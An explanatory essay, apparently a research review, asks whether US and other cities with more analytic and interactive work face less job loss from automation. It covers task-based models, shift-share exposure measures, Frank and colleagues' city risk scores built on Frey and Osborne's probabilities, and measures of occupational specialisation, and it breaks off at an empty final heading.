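# Do cities with more non-routine mental work lose fewer jobs to automation?

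## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do. Its effects on employment differ from place to place because local economies depend on different kinds of work. Industrial robots, for example, greatly affect jobs in towns that build cars but have very little effect in towns that depend on a university.

A common view is that cities where many people do analytic and interpersonal work, such as research, design, management or teaching, lose fewer jobs to automation than cities that depend on routine or physical work. The first group is also said to have more specialised occupations. The best-known work behind this claim, *Small cities face greater impact from automation* (Frank, Sun and colleagues, 2018), scored US cities by the predicted risk to their jobs.

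The two parts of the claim need different evidence. The part about jobs is causal, so testing it requires an estimate of what employment would have been without the machines. The part about specialisation is descriptive. Occupational specialisation means how unevenly a city's workers are spread across occupations, or how narrow the skills within those occupations are, and either can be measured without data on automation. A specialised city can also be vulnerable to automation. For example, a mill town where a third of the workforce tends looms is highly specialised but would probably still be vulnerable.

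### The task approach

The terms "routine" and "analytic" work come largely from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. Economists already knew that industries and firms that bought computers also employed more graduates. The usual name for this pattern, "skill-biased technical change", didn't explain it, so Autor and colleagues asked what computers do at work. Their unit of analysis is the task. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work that produces output, and a skill as a worker's capability for performing tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine may take over only some of them.

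A task is routine, in this sense, if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, whether or not the task is dull or frequent. In 2003, Autor and colleagues classed driving as non-routine because nobody could write down the rules for driving through city traffic, even though most adults do it without much thought. They explained this with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. The grid below combines this distinction with the one between mental and physical work. Each of its four cells lists two occupations and the effect that Autor and colleagues expected computers to have.

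| | Routine tasks | Non-routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental work** | Bookkeeper, bank teller: computers replace much of the work | Doctor, manager: computers make the worker more productive |
| **Physical work** | Assembly worker, parcel sorter: machines replace much of the work | Janitor, truck driver: little effect either way |

Non-routine mental work consists of analytic and interactive tasks. Analytic tasks, such as research, design or diagnosis, need judgement or problem-solving. Interactive tasks, such as managing, negotiating, teaching or persuading, involve dealing with people.

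It is easy to see why computers replaced routine work. They execute stored instructions, their price collapsed, and employers bought them to do what bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators had done. Why they should have helped doctors and managers takes another step, which Autor and colleagues set out in a small model. They write output as

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour, C is computer capital, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine tasks in production. Routine labour and computers simply add up, so a clerk and a computer are interchangeable, and the clerk's pay per unit of work has to match the price of the computer. Non-routine labour multiplies that total, so an hour of it yields more when routine input is plentiful. When computers become 1 per cent cheaper, routine pay falls by 1 per cent, and non-routine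 pay rises relative to it by 1/β per cent. Some workers then switch to non-routine tasks, and computers more than make up for the routine labour they withdraw. In practice this means that a lawyer with a fast and complete search of the case literature does better research, and a manager with timely market data makes better decisions.

The model has no unemployment. Every worker supplies a fixed amount of labour and can only change tasks, so the model predicts what kind of work people do, not how many have work. It also leaves out janitors and truck drivers, on the grounds that computers neither replaced them nor helped them much.

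US data fit the prediction about tasks fairly well. Autor and colleagues matched some 450 census occupations to ratings by Labor Department examiners, and expressed each rating as a percentile of the 1960 distribution. Between 1970 and 1998 the average job rose 11.5 percentile points in interactive tasks and 6.8 in analytic tasks, and fell 8.7 points in routine mental tasks and 4.3 in routine physical ones. Industries with a lot of routine work in 1960 also adopted computers faster, although the routine share explained only a tenth of the variation between industries. The ratings are crude, because finger dexterity stands in for routine physical work and the examiners covered service jobs thinly. The grid's boundary between routine and non-routine work also dates from 2003, when programs could not form a persuasive argument or cope with idiom. Generative AI, software that produces text, images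 and code, can now do a good deal of non-routine mental work.

### Why "routine or physical" is an awkward category

Three different groups of workers fall on the "routine or physical" side of the claim. Clerks do routine mental work, and computers can take over much of it. Assembly workers do routine physical work, which industrial robots are built to do. Home carers also do physical work, but every home and every patient is different. Autor and colleagues, following the economist Herbert Simon, point out that a machine can be less flexible if its environment is controlled. A machine would therefore need more flexibility to care for patients in their homes than to do assembly work in a factory.

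Employment data support this. Office and production jobs have declined across the developed world, and Autor and Salomons (2019) report in *New Frontiers* that since 1980, US city dwellers without a college degree have moved from this middle-skill work into low-paid jobs in cleaning, food service, security, personal care and transport. Two cities with equally little non-routine mental work may therefore have quite different prospects, depending on whether their residents assemble parts or look after the elderly. A study that groups these cities together will hide that difference in its average.

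### What counts as losing jobs

"Losing jobs to automation" can refer to several quantities. One is *exposure*, the share of a worker's work that a machine could do, whether or not the employer buys the machine. For example, a cash machine can do the parts of a bank teller's work that involve paying out notes and taking deposits, but it cannot chat with a customer or, as Autor and colleagues noted in 2003, verify a signature.

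*Displacement* begins when the bank buys the machines. ATM Marketplace, a trade publication, reports that the average urban branch had 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, a displacement of 35 per cent. But branches had become cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them, increasing the number of urban branches by 43 per cent. On those figures, 100 branches with 2,000 tellers became 143 branches with about 1,860. The *net employment effect*, which counts both lost and new jobs, is a fall of 7 per cent. Nationally, the number of tellers held steady or even rose slightly as the machines spread, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), which cites figures assembled by the economist James Bessen.

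*Unemployment* is another measure, and it counts only people who are out of work and looking for a job. A teller who retires, leaves the city or takes another job isn't counted as unemployed there, so a city can lose teller jobs while its unemployment rate stays flat.

Bank teller employment later fell. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30 per cent, as customers moved to digital and mobile banking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects 44,700 fewer by 2035. Whether automation reduced teller jobs therefore depends on the last year counted.

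*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) gives the general form of this arithmetic. A machine that takes over tasks lowers the demand for labour in those tasks (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, which raises the demand for labour in the remaining tasks, in the same industry and in others (the productivity effect). Theory alone cannot show which effect is larger, so economists usually track the employment-to-population ratio, the share of people who have a job. Unlike the unemployment rate, this ratio takes into account people who have stopped looking for work. It can also fall because newcomers arrive faster than jobs are added, so a careful study looks at the number of jobs as well.

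### What counts as a city

Many people live in one county and work in the next, so the effects of a plant closure rarely stay within one county. US researchers therefore use one of two larger units. The first is the metropolitan area, or metro, which is what most people mean by a city with its suburbs. It consists of the counties around an urban core of at least 50,000 people, together with neighbouring counties that have strong commuting ties to it. The federal Office of Management and Budget draws the boundaries, and did so under its current standards in July 2023, according to the Census Bureau's *Guidance for Metropolitan and Micropolitan Statistical Area Data Users*.

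Commuting zones are groups of counties within which most people both live and work. The US Department of Agriculture developed them in the 1980s to study rural labour markets. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas*, the method measures the tie between two counties by dividing the number of people who commute between them, in either direction, by the workforce of the smaller county. It then joins the pair with the strongest tie and repeats this until the remaining ties are too weak. The 1990 map has 741 zones, and economists normally use the 722 on the US mainland. The method sometimes produces errors, such as a preliminary 2020 zone that combined San Diego with three counties near Lake Tahoe, about nine hours away by car.

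The choice between metros and commuting zones affects how far a result applies to cities. Metros and the smaller micropolitan areas together leave out 61 per cent of US counties, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, whereas commuting zones cover the whole country and need not contain a sizeable town. A result for 722 commuting zones therefore partly reflects rural areas and small towns. Weighting each zone by its population gives cities more influence on the result, and *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2024) does this in a study of AI and local employment.

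### The shift-share measure

Nobody keeps a ready count of robots or AI programs for each US commuting zone. Economists infer the local shock from two things they do know, the industries in which local people work and the speed at which each industry has adopted the technology nationally:

exposure of place c = sum over industries i of (local job share of i) × (national adoption in i)

Suppose that car makers install 20 robots per thousand workers and all other industries install 1. A town with 30 per cent of its jobs in car making has an exposure of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7, while a town with 2 per cent has an exposure of about 1.4. Economists call this a shift-share measure because it weights national changes (the shifts) by local job shares. The researcher then tests whether employment fell further in places with higher exposure.

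A correlation between exposure and job loss shows cause and effect only if something in the formula is as good as random. In *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024) describe two ways to meet this condition. One is for the shares to be as good as random, meaning that places with many car workers and places with few would have followed the same employment trend without robots. Borusyak and colleagues find this implausible for industry shares, which they call "generic", because a large share of car workers exposes a town to robots but also to foreign competition and anything else that affects carmakers.

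The case then has to rest on the shifts, which means that the industries that automated fastest must not cluster in places already heading for unusual decline or growth. If this is true, and there are enough industries for chance to even out, exposure is as good as random even though the local job shares are not. Acemoglu and Restrepo have only 19 industries, and one of them, car making, uses 38 per cent of all robots, so they had to check that car making alone did not produce their result.

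Researchers cannot prove that the condition holds, but they can look for signs that it fails. Acemoglu and Restrepo use adoption figures from European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics, so that a slump limited to American firms cannot drive the measure. Huang does much the same for AI. Both studies also find that, after adjusting for differences in local conditions, the exposed places had not been diverging from the others in the decades before the technology arrived. This is reassuring, but a shock that hit the same industry on both continents at the same time could still look like an effect of robots.

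The formula can also confuse the effect of automation with other causes of job loss. If only factories adopt a technology, places with more factories automatically get a higher exposure, and American manufacturing has shrunk for many reasons besides machines. Borusyak and colleagues therefore insist that a study of this kind hold constant the total share of local jobs in the adopting industries.

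### Relative and aggregate effects

Even a sound comparison of places measures only the gap between them. Suppose employment falls by 2 per cent in a heavily exposed zone and rises by 1 per cent in a lightly exposed one. The gap is 3 points, the same as if employment had risen by 3 and 6 per cent, or fallen by 10 and 7. The comparison therefore misses any effect a technology has on all places equally, for example by making goods cheaper everywhere. Huang's main result is a gap of this kind. Between 2010 and 2021, the employment-to-population ratio fell by 1.25 percentage points more in a zone at the 75th percentile of AI exposure than in one at the 25th.

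To get from differences between places to a national total, an economist has to model how places affect each other. Acemoglu and Restrepo did this for robots. One more robot per thousand workers lowers the local employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points relative to a place with no exposure, but lowers the national ratio by only about 0.2 points, because the rest of the country gains from cheaper goods and shares in the profits. Unlike the local estimate, the national one depends on the model's assumptions. This matters less for the claim about cities than it would for a claim about the nation, because "fewer jobs lost than elsewhere" compares places with each other.

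### Three tests

Evidence that non-routine mental work protects a city's jobs can take three forms, in rising order of strength:

- (a) places with more non-routine mental work have lower predicted risk;
- (b) places more exposed to a technology lost more jobs;
- (c) under an equal shock, places with more non-routine mental work lost fewer jobs.

In test (a), the researcher gives each occupation a risk score and averages the scores over a city's jobs, which requires no record of how employment changed. If managers and scientists have low scores, a city with many of them will be rated safe almost by construction. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that such scores are uninformative about the eventual effect on employment because they leave out how other sectors and occupations respond.

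Test (b) uses historical data instead of a forecast, and it can establish that a technology reduced employment in the places that adopted it. It gives indirect evidence on whether non-routine mental work protects jobs. A city with many researchers and hardly any factories adopts few robots, so its record doesn't show how many jobs it would have lost if it had adopted more.

Only test (c) addresses resistance directly. Take two cities where car making has the same share of jobs, so that robots reach both to the same degree. In one city the other residents mostly design, sell and manage, while in the other they mostly pack and file. If the first city lost fewer jobs once the robots came, its non-routine work did something more than keep robots away. With many cities, a researcher would estimate

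change in employment = a + b × exposure + d × N + e × (exposure × N) + error

where N is the share of non-routine mental work. If the technology costs jobs, b is negative. The term with d absorbs any growth that cities rich in such work would have enjoyed anyway, which a simple comparison of winners and losers would mistake for resistance. Resistance itself is e, and the claim requires it to be positive.

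Even then, the result needs careful interpretation because N is not randomly assigned to cities. Cities with a lot of non-routine mental work also tend to be larger and have more graduates, and either could explain smaller job losses. Adding the products of exposure with city size and with education to the equation would help separate these explanations, provided that enough cities combine, say, a small population with a large share of analytic work.

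## Scoring a city's automation risk from its mix of jobs

Frank and colleagues scored US cities by combining two sets of numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics supplied the number of workers in about 700 occupations in each of 380 urban areas in 2014. An earlier study supplied, for each occupation, a probability that computers will be able to do the work. The score, which they call expected job impact, is the average probability over all the jobs in a city:

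E = sum over occupations of (share of local jobs) × (probability of computerisation)

The example below has three groups of workers and invented probabilities.

| Group | Probability of computerisation | Share of jobs in City A | Share of jobs in City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and retail workers | 0.9 | 50% | 20% |
| Analysts | 0.1 | 20% | 50% |
| Carers | 0.3 | 30% | 30% |
| Expected job impact | | 0.56 | 0.32 |

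City A's score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.56. City B has more analysts and fewer production and retail workers, so its score is 0.32.

Analysts have the same probability of automation in both cities, as do shop workers, so the gap between the cities' scores comes entirely from their job mix. The score measures only exposure to automation, not whether a displaced shop worker would find a new job more easily in City B.

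### Scores of US cities

Real cities differ less than these two. In Frank and colleagues' ranking, scores range from 0.51 in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, to 0.73 in Mayagüez, Puerto Rico. Washington and Boston are near the low end, and Las Vegas and the resort town of Myrtle Beach near the high end.

Larger cities tend to have lower scores. E falls by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in city size. The 50 largest cities taken together score 0.60, and the 50 smallest score 0.65. But size explains only 28 per cent of the variation between cities (a correlation of −0.53). Ithaca and Corvallis, two small university towns, both have lower scores than New York or Los Angeles. Large cities still have far more exposed workers in total. On the study's estimates, a city ten times as large has about 9.5 times as many.

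The claim is about the kind of work people do, and city size is only a rough guide to that. Frank and colleagues therefore also measured how much of each type of task a city's jobs involve, using O*NET, a US government database that rates occupations on hundreds of skills and activities.

| Type of task | Correlation with expected job impact | Correlation with city size |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | −0.79 | 0.50 |
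| Non-routine interactive | −0.73 | 0.52 |
| Routine mental | 0.47 | −0.14 |
| Non-routine manual | 0.64 | −0.30 |
| Routine physical | 0.83 | −0.49 |

Cities with more analytic and interactive work have clearly lower predicted risk, and the relationship is stronger than the one with city size. Cities with more non-routine manual work have higher predicted risk, and this relationship is stronger than the one with routine mental work. This second finding is more surprising, because Autor and colleagues expected computers to have little effect on non-routine manual work.

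### Which occupations produce the gap

Frank and colleagues also broke down the difference between two cities, m and n, by occupation:

E_m − E_n = sum over occupations of (p − E_n) × (share in m − share in n)

where p is the occupation's probability of computerisation. Subtracting E_n from each probability leaves the total unchanged, because the differences in job shares add up to zero, but it gives each occupation's contribution the right sign. In the example above, analysts' share of jobs is 30 points lower in City A than in City B. Multiplying −0.3 by their probability of 0.1 gives −0.03, as if a shortage of analysts made City A safer. With City B's average subtracted, the contribution is (0.1 − 0.32) × (−0.3) = 0.066, which adds to City A's risk as it should. Production and retail workers add another 0.174 and carers add nothing, which makes up the full gap of 0.24.

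In the US data, cashiers contribute most to the gap in automation risk between the 50 smallest and the 50 largest cities, because they have a high probability of automation and are more common in small cities. Software developers also widen the gap, since they have a low probability and are more common in large cities. Elementary school teachers narrow it, because they also have a low probability but make up a larger share of jobs in small cities. Low-risk occupations account for more of the gap than high-risk ones.

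### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities come from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). Frey and Osborne wanted to know which jobs could be automated with advances in machine learning and robotics, including jobs that earlier economists had classed as non-routine.

They first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and judge whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks in each one, given enough data. They labelled the occupation 1 if so and 0 if not. Cashiers, dishwashers and taxi drivers got a 1, while physicians, physicists and childcare workers got a 0. They labelled only the occupations they felt confident about.

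To extend these labels to 702 occupations, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET ratings for abilities that they expected machines to lack for another decade or two. They called these abilities "bottlenecks" and sorted them into three kinds:

- perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and working in cramped spaces);
- creative intelligence (originality and knowledge of the fine arts);
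- social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others).

A statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier then learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the label varied with the nine ratings. It computes a number f for each occupation, which can be any size, and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

Occupations with similar ratings get similar probabilities, and an occupation very unlike any of the 70 gets a probability near one half. To check the model, Frey and Osborne repeatedly fitted it to half of the labelled occupations and used it to predict the labels of the other half. It ranked an automatable occupation above a non-automatable one about 89 per cent of the time. The model therefore reproduces the researchers' judgements well, but this is not evidence that those judgements were right.

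The study became famous for its estimate that 47 per cent of US employment was at "high risk", meaning in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7. Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs might be automatable within "perhaps a decade or two", but that they had not tried to estimate how many would actually be automated. The figure depends heavily on the cut-off. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) calculated that 64 per cent of jobs would be at high risk with a cut-off of 0.5, and only 31 per cent with a cut-off of 0.9. The city scores avoid this problem because they use the probabilities themselves rather than a cut-off.

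City scores are still affected by problems with the occupation labels. Coelli and Borland point out that the Oxford group labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although O*NET lists interviewing workers and conferring with company officials among their tasks. They also object to the assumption that enough data would be available, because collecting information is a large part of many professional jobs.

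### Why cities with many analysts get low scores

The labels already contained much of the pattern that later appeared across cities. Coelli and Borland list the 70 occupations by type of task. The Oxford group labelled 19 of the 20 routine occupations as automatable, but only 13 of the 37 that involve non-routine mental work. The model then extended this pattern to the other occupations. On O*NET's scale, the low-risk occupations average 51 for both originality and social perceptiveness, while the high-risk ones average 32 for originality and 37 for social perceptiveness.

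As a result, only 12 per cent of US employment in non-routine mental occupations counted as high-risk in 2013, compared with 81 per cent in routine mental occupations. If a city replaced a tenth of its jobs, all of them clerical, with analytic and managerial ones, and the old and new jobs were typical of their groups, the share of its employment at high risk would fall by about 7 percentage points. The share would fall by this much even if computers never displaced any clerks.

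Cities with many analysts and managers therefore score low partly because of how the scores are constructed. The scores also reflect real job counts, such as the higher concentration of software developers in large US cities. The experts may have been right that creative and social work is hard to automate, but the scores are built on that assumption, so they can't also be evidence for it. Frank and colleagues took some reassurance from a ranking that "appears to make sense", with technology and research centres at the safe end and places that depend on tourism or farming at the other, but anyone who shared the experts' assumptions would have expected the same order.

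For physical work, the probabilities contradict the assumptions behind them. Frey and Osborne included dexterity and cramped workspaces because they expected both to protect jobs from automation. But Coelli and Borland found that occupations that need more dexterity, or more work in cramped spaces, tend to have higher probabilities of automation. Coelli and Borland think the hand-made labels are the likely cause. A city with many repair workers, cleaners and home carers may therefore get a worse score than those assumptions justify.

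### How much error the ranking can survive

Frank and colleagues accept that the probabilities may be badly off as forecasts. They argue that the scores can still show which cities face more risk than others, even if the estimated level of risk for any one city is unreliable. They support this in three ways.

They first repeated the analysis with more cautious job scores, which Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn had produced for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Under these scores, only 9 per cent of US jobs were at high risk, rather than 47 per cent. Larger cities still came out safer, but the relationship was much weaker. The risk score fell by 1.24 points, rather than 3.2, for each tenfold increase in city size. The correlation was −0.26, so size explained only about 7 per cent of the variation.

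The cautious scores are a less independent check than they seem, because they rely on Frey and Osborne's view of which work is hard to automate. Arntz and co-authors reasoned that people in the same occupation do different tasks, so only some of them could be replaced. According to Coelli and Borland, Arntz and co-authors took survey data on individual workers' tasks, estimated how those tasks relate to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and used the result to predict a probability for each worker. Coelli and Borland also argue that the total is lower mostly because the survey sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational groups, which obscures differences between occupations. This coarse grouping may also have weakened the relationship with city size.

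In the second check, Frank and colleagues added a random error to each occupation's original probability, recalculated every city's score, and repeated this 500 times for each size of error. With errors of up to about 0.15 in either direction, the correlation with city size stayed close to the original. It weakened with larger errors, but was still clearly negative with errors of up to 0.5. In the third check, they removed occupations at random, and no trial reversed the relationship until they had removed half of them.

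Random errors in the automation probabilities have little effect on the ranking of cities. Suppose cashiers make up 3 per cent of jobs in one city and 2 per cent in another. If the probability for cashiers is wrong by 0.5, the gap between the two cities' risk scores changes by only 0.5 × 0.01, or half a percentage point. With hundreds of occupations, some errors widen the gap and others narrow it, so most of them cancel out.

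Errors that all go in the same direction for one kind of work don't cancel out. Suppose a technology is good at analysis but poor at handling objects and dealing with people, so that the probabilities in the two-city example become 0.7 for analysts, 0.3 for production and retail workers, and 0.1 for carers. City A's score falls to 0.32 and City B's rises to 0.44, which reverses their ranking. No probability changes by more than 0.6, but the changes follow the same distinction between kinds of work that separates the two cities. A test that adds random errors to the probabilities would almost never produce this pattern.

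There was already reason to take this possibility seriously in 2013, when Frey and Osborne noted that engineers had made great progress on driving and reading handwriting, both considered non-routine tasks in 2003. They also wrote that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable". Yet software developers are among the low-risk occupations that make large cities look safe in the scores. Generative AI can now do part of this work, and scores designed for it rank cities quite differently.

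### European regions and Chinese cities

Crowley, Doran and McCann (2021) applied the same probabilities to Europe in *The vulnerability of European regional labour markets to job automation*. They used the 2018 Labour Force Survey to calculate the share of each region's workers in occupations with a probability above 0.7. The average across regions in 24 countries was about 30 per cent, and risk was lowest in Norway and highest in Romania. Densely populated regions and those with a wide spread of unrelated industries had lower risk. Regions with many clerks, craft workers and machine operators had higher risk.

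The result for density broadly agrees with the US result for city size. But a regional average can hide large local differences. *Automation and Irish Towns* (Crowley and Doran, 2019) estimated that two in five Irish jobs were at high risk and found that many high-risk towns had low-risk neighbours.

The pattern is less clear in China. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Impacts on China's Polarized Job Market*, calculated E for 102 Chinese cities from the 2010 census and found no strong relationship between city size and risk. The average E was 79 per cent, far above any US city, largely because so many people worked in farming and manufacturing. Beijing scored 64 per cent and Shanghai 67, but Nanyang, a very large city where 79 per cent of workers were in farming and other primary industries, scored 83.

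Chen and colleagues found a relationship between city size and predicted risk when they split the cities into two groups. They used the number of elite universities and the frequency of high-speed trains to identify 20 cities that the central government had favoured. Larger cities had lower predicted risk within this group, where the effect of size was stronger than in the United States, but higher predicted risk among the other 82. The favoured cities had grown into centres of finance, research and services, while many of the others had specialised in farming, mining or manufacturing as they grew.

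Large US cities have low automation risk scores because they have many jobs with a low probability of automation. A large city without such jobs gets a high score, so it is hard to argue that size itself protects a city.

The Chinese figures need more caution than the American ones. The team matched 413 Chinese occupations to American ones, with the help of three students, and assumed that the work was equally easy to automate in both countries. They also gave leaders of political bodies and state-owned enterprises a risk of zero because they could find no American equivalent. Three of the researchers, including Frank, had also worked on the US study.

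The European and Chinese studies show how occupations are distributed across other countries, but they take the Oxford group's probabilities as given, so they don't test them independently. If the group was wrong about which jobs are safe, all of these maps contain the same error.

### Comparing the probabilities with actual employment

Coelli and Borland tested whether, among 701 US occupations, those with higher automation probabilities had slower employment growth between 2013 and 2018. They did not expect the probabilities to match employment changes exactly, since employment changes for many reasons besides technology.

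Employment grew slightly more slowly in the high-risk occupations than in the rest, by about 7.4 per cent over the five years compared with 10.9 per cent, but this difference could have been due to chance. Using the probabilities of automation themselves gave a clearer result. Employment in an occupation with a probability of 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a probability of 0, but the probabilities explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in growth.

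Most of this relationship disappeared once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether each occupation was routine or non-routine, and mental or physical. The difference associated with the probabilities shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The older task categories predicted growth better, with routine mental occupations growing by only about 1 per cent and the other three groups by 11 or 12 per cent each. One of the most conspicuous errors in the probabilities was for personal care aides. Frey and Osborne had put them at high risk, but their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

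If each group of occupations had grown at its national rate everywhere, a city of home carers and cleaners would have added jobs about as fast as a city of analysts and managers, while a city full of clerks would have grown slowly. The city scores would have predicted only part of this, because they also give high risk to much physical work, both routine and non-routine.

The check covered only five years, which is a short time to test a forecast about the next decade or two, and employers had not yet adopted many of the technologies Frey and Osborne had in mind. The US economy was also growing throughout the period, which could hide displacement in occupations where demand was rising. Because Coelli and Borland compared occupations nationally, their results can't show whether a cashier in a city with many analysts was more or less likely to keep a job than a cashier elsewhere.

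Frank and colleagues didn't compare their scores with later employment in each city either. They state that expected job impact may be unrelated to changes in net employment, and they describe the scores as an upper limit on the unemployment that technology could cause. The study therefore passes only test (a). Data on actual automation are needed to determine whether cities with low scores later lost fewer jobs.

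## Why large cities specialise, and whether specialisation protects them

Large US cities get low risk scores partly because experts such as software developers hold a larger share of their jobs. One explanation for this larger share goes back to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that a farmer in the Scottish Highlands had to be butcher, baker and brewer for his own family, while a porter could make a living only in a great town. A larger market lets people divide work more finely because it gives each specialist enough to do.

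*Is the Division of Labour Limited by the Extent of the Market?* (Duranton and Jayet, 2011) turns this idea into a model. Each industry has one central task and several peripheral ones. In road haulage, for example, the central task is driving, and the peripheral ones include repairing lorries, loading cargo and taking orders. Generalists can do all of these but are best at driving. Specialists can do only one peripheral task, but they do it faster than generalists. The model doesn't allow part-time specialists, so a town has one only if there is enough work to fill a full-time job.

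Suppose a mechanic can look after 20 lorries. In a town with 19 lorries, the drivers do their own repairs. A town with 30 lorries has one mechanic, who looks after two-thirds of them, and a town with 210 has ten mechanics, who look after 95 per cent. The mechanics' share falls as a town grows from 20 lorries to 39, but on average it is higher in larger towns. Output per worker is also higher there, because mechanics repair lorries faster than drivers do.

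The model predicts that scarce occupations have a larger share of jobs in larger cities. Duranton and Jayet tested this with 1990 French census data on 4.3 million workers in 454 occupations and 360 urban areas. Within each industry, they sorted occupations into four groups, from the most common to the scarcest. Nationally, secretaries and cleaners were among the most common occupations, and glass blowers and private-sector archivists were among the scarcest. In the study's 2004 working version, the scarcest group was about 70 per cent more frequent relative to the most common group in Paris than in the smallest cities.

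Paris also has many head offices, so scarce managerial jobs, rather than a finer division of labour, might explain this result. Duranton and Jayet therefore compared workers only within broad groups, such as managers or manual workers, and the result hardly changed. The pattern was strongest in manufacturing, perhaps because French statisticians divide factory jobs into finer categories than service jobs. Either way, large markets support specialised physical jobs as well as specialised mental ones.

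### What job advertisements add

Specialists need people to coordinate them. Frank and colleagues found that firms in larger US cities have more workers on average, and they argue that large firms can support both specialists and the managers who organise their work.

Atalay, Sotelo and Tannenbaum (2024), in *The Geography of Job Tasks*, found signs of this in 6.3 million US online job advertisements from 2012 to 2017. They sorted commuting zones by population into ten groups with about equal numbers of workers, and counted the words for each type of task in the advertisements. Advertisements in the largest zones scored 0.30 standard deviations higher for analytic tasks than those in the smallest zones, 0.24 higher for interactive tasks and 0.18 lower for routine physical tasks. Advertisements in the largest zones also mentioned dealing with colleagues and with people outside the firm more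 often.

When Atalay and colleagues compare advertisements for the same occupation, part of each gap remains: 16 per cent for analytic tasks, 26 per cent for interactive tasks and 53 per cent for routine physical tasks. A financial analyst in New York may therefore do different work from one in Lincoln, Nebraska. The city risk scores do not reflect this because they give each occupation the same probability of automation everywhere.

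Atalay and colleagues also measured specialisation directly. They listed 399 tasks as verb-noun pairs, such as "conduct research" or "maintain inventory", and calculated how little the tasks in different advertisements overlap. If two advertisements each mention four tasks and have one in common, their dissimilarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Jobs within the same firm, and within the same occupation, are less alike in larger zones. Within firms, dissimilarity rises more steeply with zone size for firms that serve local customers than for factories, mines and farms, which can sell elsewhere. This fits Smith's explanation, because a factory with customers across the country depends less on the size of the local market.

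The additional analytic and interactive work is mostly in jobs that require a college degree. Atalay and colleagues found that such work barely increases with the size of the zone among jobs that require only a high school diploma. A large city's task mix is therefore weak evidence of what work its residents without degrees do.

### How a city can be both diverse and specialised

Frank and colleagues measured specialisation with normalised Shannon entropy, which shows how evenly a city's workers are spread over its occupations:

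H = −(sum over occupations of p × ln p) / ln N

where p is an occupation's share of local jobs and N is the number of occupations in the city. H is 1 if all occupations are the same size, and close to 0 if nearly everyone has the same job. A low value therefore means a specialised city.

If three occupations have equal shares of the jobs, the sum is 3 × 0.366 = 1.099. Dividing by ln 3, also 1.099, gives an H of 1.0. If the occupations have 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the jobs, the sum is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639, and H is about 0.58.

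Larger US cities have more distinct occupations but lower entropy. This is possible because entropy also depends on how evenly jobs are spread across occupations. The example below compares an invented town with an invented city. The last column is 1 divided by the sum of the squared job shares, an index that Duranton and Jayet used for French cities.

| | Job shares (%) | Occupations | Normalised entropy | Diversity index |
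|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| City | 40, 20, 20, 10, 5, 5 | 6 | 0.86 | 3.9 |

The city is more specialised than the town when measured by entropy, but more diverse when measured by the index. In France, the index rises strongly with city size (a rank correlation of 0.71). The French result, which seems to show that large cities are diverse, therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the American result, which seems to show that they are specialised.

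Frank and colleagues divide by ln N because a large city may have a few workers in a rare occupation just because it has more people. But this can overcorrect. If ten glass blowers move to a town that has three occupations with 1,000 workers each, H falls from 1.0 to 0.81, although they are only 0.3 per cent of the workforce. One more rare occupation lowers H much less in a city that already has hundreds of occupations, but part of the fall in H with city size could still come from occupations that employ very few people.

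Skill entropy largely avoids this problem because it uses the same list of 230 O*NET skills for every city. Frank and colleagues average the skill profiles of a city's jobs and apply the same formula to the result. Skill entropy also falls with city size. But a city's average doesn't show how specialised each job is. A city of surgeons and programmers would use a broad mix of skills even though each job is narrow. Frank and colleagues therefore also used a measure called Theil entropy to compare the range of skills in each job with the range in the whole city, and found that larger cities have a higher proportion of specialised jobs.

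### Which jobs large cities specialise in

To see which jobs are behind this pattern, Frank and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups with similar skills. They then estimated how the number of workers in each group varies with total employment:

number of workers = constant × (city size)^β

If β is 1, the group has the same share of jobs in cities of every size. If β is above 1, its share is larger in larger cities. The table uses the estimates of β to compare two cities, one ten times as large as the other.

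| Group of jobs | β | Number of workers | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, such as mathematicians and chemists | 1.39 | 25 times as many | 2.5 times as large |
| Managerial | 1.08 | 12 times as many | 1.2 times as large |
| Service and entertainment | 0.94 | 8.7 times as many | 0.87 times as large |

Large cities therefore differ mostly in their higher share of technical jobs. They also have a higher share of managers, which fits the idea that specialists need coordination, but that difference is much smaller.

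These estimates compare cities of different sizes in 2014 and don't follow any city as it grows. A town that doubles in size because a warehouse company moves there won't necessarily gain many chemists. Many Chinese cities grew while specialising in mining or manufacturing.

### Whether specialised cities have lower predicted risk

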